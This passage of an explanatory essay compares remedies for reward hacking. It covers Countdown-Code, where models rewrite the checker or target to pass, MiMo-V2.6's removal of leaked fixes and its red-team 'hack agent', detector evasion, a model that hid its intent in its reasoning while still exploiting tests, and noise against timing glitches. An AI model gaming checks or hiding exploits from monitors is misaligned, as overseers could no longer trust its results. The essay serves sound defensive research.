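*Countdown-Code* compares several remedies for the same exploit. The task is to combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. A language model receives one file with the puzzle and another with the program that checks the answer, and it can edit both. It can solve the puzzle, change the target to a number it can reach, or rewrite the checker to accept anything. The researchers can compute whether the model solved the original puzzle, so they can measure exploitation exactly.

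The researchers first trained models to imitate about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model, about 1.2 percent of which passed the check by cheating. They then used reinforcement learning to reward passing the check. One model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ended up cheating on 96 percent of the puzzles. It did not learn to cheat when it was trained without the imitation stage.

The researchers tried several remedies on this model. In the table, the true reward is the share of puzzles that the model really solved.

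| Remedy | Exploit rate | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Strict warning against tampering | Below 20% | Falls to zero |
| Milder warning | Below 20% | Settles near 0.40 |
| Instruction to cheat during training, removed for testing | Near zero once removed | Falls early, then partly recovers |
| Penalty for detected tampering | Below 20% | Recovers and keeps improving |
| Cheating solutions removed before imitation | Near zero throughout | About 0.78, the highest |

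The strict warning would have looked like a success if judged by exploit rate alone, because a model that neither solves tasks nor cheats has a low exploit rate. Noise can mislead in the same way if it leaves an agent unable to carry out either the exploit or the intended strategy.

The penalties were surprisingly effective for their size. An honest solution earned 1, a failure earned 0 and a detected exploit earned 1 − p, with p set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Even with the largest penalty, cheating earned 0.25, so a model that maximized expected reward would cheat on any puzzle it had less than a 25 percent chance of solving. With the smallest penalty, it would cheat whenever its chance was below 75 percent.

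The training method may explain why the models cheated less than this. It compares eight answers to the same puzzle and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Once some of the eight are honest solutions, they outrank the exploits even if the penalty is small. Larger penalties still reduced cheating more, and their effect carried over to other programming tasks. As the penalty rose, the exploit rate among answers that passed the visible tests fell from 38 to 15 percent on one standard set of problems and from 14 to 3 percent on a harder set.

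This is close to a best case for penalties, because cheating in this environment always changes a file in a way that a simple comparison can detect. Few environments have such a reliable detector.

Filtering the data needs no detector during reinforcement learning, but it leaves the loophole open. Filtering worked for a model that hadn't found the exploit by itself. Two of the eight models the researchers tested discovered it during reinforcement learning without any imitation, so filtered data wouldn't have protected them.

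The models also used different exploits. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the checker, while the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct always changed the target. Making the checker read-only, with no other change, would have stopped nearly all of the larger model's exploits but none of the smaller one's.

### Removing leaked answers

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes applying several of these remedies at once while training the company's large language models. Many training tasks required the model to repair a real bug in published software, and tests checked whether the repair worked. The model sometimes found the official fix instead of working out its own. In one case it installed a newer version of the program it was supposed to repair and read the corrected code.

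The engineers prepared each environment by

- deleting logs, leftover patches, compiled files and caches that could reveal the answer
- removing every later version from the project's history
- cutting off network access to published fixes
- telling the model not to look for existing solutions.

They then set a dedicated "hack agent" to attack the prepared environments, giving it examples of known exploits and having it search for others. It found many that the engineers hadn't seen in training and that their clean-up had missed. They fixed these and ran the agent again, and it found more. They repeated this until the agent could no longer find a working exploit in any environment.

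During training, the engineers continued to audit the model's attempts. An automatic grader also set the reward of confirmed exploits to zero. Suppose that 4 of 16 attempts at a task are honest successes, 4 are exploits and 8 fail. The training method subtracts the average reward of all 16 attempts from each attempt's reward. Without the grader, the average is 0.5, and honest successes and exploits both get +0.5. If the grader catches every exploit, the average drops to 0.25, so honest successes get +0.75 and exploits get −0.25.

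The share of attempts that the system logged as confirmed exploits stayed below 2 percent throughout training. Each training step included about 25,000 attempts, so a rate of 2 percent would still mean about 500 exploits per step. The logged share leaves out any exploits the grader missed, and *MiMo-V2.6* doesn't separate the effects of the different measures.

Noise would do little against leaked answers. If half of the model's commands failed at random, it could retry, and at least one of five attempts to download a fix would succeed 97 percent of the time. An honest repair usually takes many more commands than a download, so noise would disrupt it more.

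### What repairs and penalties can miss

The main objection to repairing the reward or the environment is that designers can only fix the exploits they have found. The hack agent kept finding new exploits in environments that experienced engineers had already fixed, and the engineers expected the model to discover more as it improved.

Detectors have a related weakness. In the programming tasks outside its own environment, *Countdown-Code* used a language model to recognise exploits. Its labels matched those of human annotators in 75 to 97 percent of cases, depending on the model and the task. At the lower end, an exploit with a very high reward would still be worth using unless detected exploits were also penalised.

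Penalties can also teach an agent to avoid detection. Suppose an obvious exploit earns a reward of 5 and a detector catches it 90 percent of the time, while a disguised version earns 4 and is caught 10 percent of the time. If getting caught reduces the reward to zero, the expected rewards are 0.5 and 3.6, so training favours the disguised version, much as jitter favours versions of an exploit that tolerate mistimed inputs.

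Detecting only some exploits can even reinforce the missed ones more strongly. If the grader in the example with 16 attempts catches three of the four exploits, the average reward is 0.31. The missed exploit then gets an advantage of +0.69, compared with +0.5 without a grader.

There is some evidence that training pressure can teach a model to hide an exploit without giving it up. *Countdown-Code* cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which a reasoning model could edit both its programs and the tests. At first it openly rewrote the grading scripts. Under stronger training pressure, it learned to hide its intentions in its written reasoning but continued to exploit the tests at a high rate. Preventing the model from editing the tests avoids this problem, because the attempt then fails whether or not the model hides it.

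Finally, a repair can introduce a new flaw. Raghuvanshi and colleagues wanted to reward agents in their store after every period instead of giving them a single score at the end. The simplest such reward, the change in cash, would have taught an agent that discounts future rewards to sell what was on the shelves and never restock, because buying stock costs money now and brings in sales only later. They avoided this by counting unsold stock at its resale value. The rewards from all the periods then add up to the business's final growth, as potential-based rewards would.

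### Noise as cover for unknown bugs

Sticky actions make every sequence of exact inputs less reliable, including sequences that nobody has discovered, so designers don't need a list of known exploits. They only have to choose a level of noise high enough to make such sequences not worth using but low enough to keep the intended strategy workable.

A training run often explores far more than the testing that came before it. Suppose an agent has a one in a million chance per episode of finding a timing glitch. A test of 100,000 episodes would have less than a 10 percent chance of finding it. In a training run of 10 million episodes, the agent would almost certainly find it and could then learn to repeat it. If the glitch needs 20 exact inputs and allows one attempt per episode, a stickiness of 0.25 would make attempting it worse on average than playing as intended, even if the glitch gave 100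 times the intended return.

Repair and noise therefore suit different bugs. Suppose a game contains ten unknown exploits, five that need exact timing and five that tolerate imprecise timing. Testing finds four of the five tolerant ones but only one of the five timing bugs, because those are harder to hit by chance. If designers repair what they found, five exploits remain. If they only add noise, and it defeats all the timing bugs, the five tolerant ones remain. If they do both, one remains. Real noise will miss some timing bugs, particularly short ones that the agent can retry without penalty, but each method still covers much of what the other misses.

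StoreBench, *Countdown-Code* and *MiMo-V2.6* support repair for flaws in scoring and for leaked answers, but they don't compare it with injected noise, and most of the exploits they describe would still work under noise. They provide little evidence about one-frame glitches. For a known glitch, repair is the better choice when designers can edit the game, since it works however much reward the glitch gives and doesn't disturb the controls. Researchers who use a published game and want to compare scores with earlier results may not be able to edit it. They can then exclude runs that use the glitch, as researchers did with the treasure room curse, or add noise.

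Designers who combine noise with corrections to the reward or environment should first find and repair exploits with the noise off, because noise can hide a bug from the search. They can then train the agent with noise and test it without noise to check for suppressed exploits. Regression tests should also run without noise, since noise may by chance prevent a test from triggering an exploit that still exists.

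Noise also makes audits harder to repeat, but designers can avoid this by recording the seed, the number from which a program generates its random values. StoreBench uses a separate random sequence for each purpose, so an extra action in one part of the store doesn't change unrelated random events. Replaying the same actions reproduces the accounts exactly. If designers generate control jitter in the same way, they can replay a suspicious episode with its original delays and then rerun the agent without them.
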